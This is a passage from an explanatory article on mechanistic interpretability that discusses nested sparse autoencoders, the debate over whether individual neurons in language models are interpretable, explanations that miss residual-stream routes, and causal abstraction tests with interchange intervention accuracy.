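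Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the entries of the smaller ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its own entries.

In the apple example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with A" but not "apple". If "apple" absorbs the general feature, the small dictionary outputs nothing for this word, and its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If the general entry activates, the error is 1. Absorption reduces the penalties by 0.59λ but adds 1 to the small dictionary's error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

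Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption with nested dictionaries than with ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B. The nested dictionaries were also better at detecting a chosen concept with a few entries and at removing one concept without disturbing others, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. Researchers still choose the dictionary sizes, and training may put a common specific feature in the smallest dictionary ahead of a rare general one, because the common feature reduces the total error more. An entry's place in the nesting is therefore only a rough guide to its level in the network.

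Dictionary features are also less precise than they first appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Different teams also got different dictionaries from the same model.

### The case for single neurons

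Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as dictionary features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on one grammar task.

Cammarata makes the broadest claim, based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activations. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two poles with one main job each.

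Cammarata also reinterprets the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cat faces and car fronts both contain a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face. Its responses seemed unrelated because people had described them in terms of objects, but they make sense if the neuron detects pointed shapes. A neuron can thus seem uninterpretable just because people have looked for its meaning at the wrong level of abstraction.

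InceptionV1 also provides the clearest evidence on how depth affects interpretability. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the design to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and then found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The last layer's features had been hard to interpret because the layer had learned badly, not because they were abstract. For language models, Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function varies with depth, but also with how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single function.

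The share of neurons that count as having a single job depends heavily on the definition. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in which Bills and colleagues had found 1.7% interpretable. The sampling error on the new figure is only about four percentage points, but the earlier study counted neurons whose activations an explanation could predict, while the new one counts neurons with one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, similarly objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

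Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is still fairly easy, because a description as general as "American places" would often be enough to pass it for a neuron that detects Colorado. The researchers also replaced neurons' activations with ones predicted token by token from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

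One study found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in a model's expert layers, which process only the tokens sent to them, raised the loss by just 2.9%. A person could therefore ignore most neurons on any one token and still explain most of the prediction.

That may still leave too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without expert layers, by a factor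 of 1.4 to 6.1. This complicates Olah's conjecture, because a stronger model can have clearer individual concepts while a full explanation of each prediction gets longer.

Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons this way and explains each meaning separately.

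They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If so, an early neuron can produce a feature in a form that the final output step could use directly, as the middle reading requires.

### Accurate explanations that miss a route

Suppose a neuron in layer 20 adds 2 points to the score for "dog", and a fur feature from layer 3 adds 1 point through the residual stream. A researcher could describe every neuron in layer 20 correctly and still not explain a third of the score. For a hairless dog, the score would fall from 3 to 2 even if layer 20 did not change.

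The omission arises because a layer's neurons account only for what that layer adds to the residual stream. Describing the whole stream after layer 20, at every position in the input, would avoid the omission, since everything the later layers compute depends on that stream. However, the description would have to be nearly complete, because a dictionary that left 10% of the stream's variation unexplained could miss the fur feature.

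People can also do less with a correct explanation when a network has parallel paths to the same output. Shone and Dunlap found that language models recall facts by several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could interpret each path.

Other methods leave out a level by design. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each point. They describe these concepts as a small set that the model can use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Someone who read only these concepts could follow much of the model's reasoning but miss a low-level feature that affected the same answer.

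According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries more generally that even if people can understand some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that their understanding is complete. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might have another role when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and labelling both correctly wouldn't reveal that role.

### Can one high-level description be enough?

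Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a single short description of what a network does, such as "it recognises the animal and outputs its name". They match each variable in the description with part of the network, then check whether changing that part has the effect the description predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this method to language networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

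Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b, then adds c. S is 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. The researcher runs the network on the first problem but replaces the activations matched to S with those from the second. If the description is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy.

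The same method can test whether a description has missed a lower-level route. Suppose that, according to the description, the label depends only on the "dog" feature. Of 100 swaps of that feature, 80 use two photographs with similar fur and 20 use two with different fur. If the predicted label is right in all 80 swaps with similar fur but in only 8 of the 20 with different fur, the overall accuracy is 88%. However, all 12 errors occur where the fur conflicts with the swapped feature, which is strong evidence that fur also affects the label. The choice of test pairs can therefore matter more than the overall score.

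Matching the description's variables to the network is a harder problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the matching can be any function, however complicated. In the addition example, a flexible enough function could recover the original numbers from the activations, compute S itself and then set the activations to values that make the network output 12. The network would pass the test even though the function did the addition.

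They showed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The untrained models couldn't do this, yet an algorithm for the task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with flexible matching.

Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear matching, in which each variable corresponds to fixed directions in the activations. This assumes that the network represents its features linearly, and if it doesn't, a correct description could fail the test. Sutter and colleagues argue that without some assumption about how networks represent features, there is no principled way to decide how complex the matching can be. It also helps to run the same matching procedure on an untrained network, because a description that fits the trained and untrained networks equally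 well is little evidence of what training produced.

Flexible matching could also hide the kind of route that the middle reading describes. If the function matched with "dog" includes some information about fur, each swap will transfer that information too. The 12 failures in the example would then disappear, and the one-level description would seem complete.
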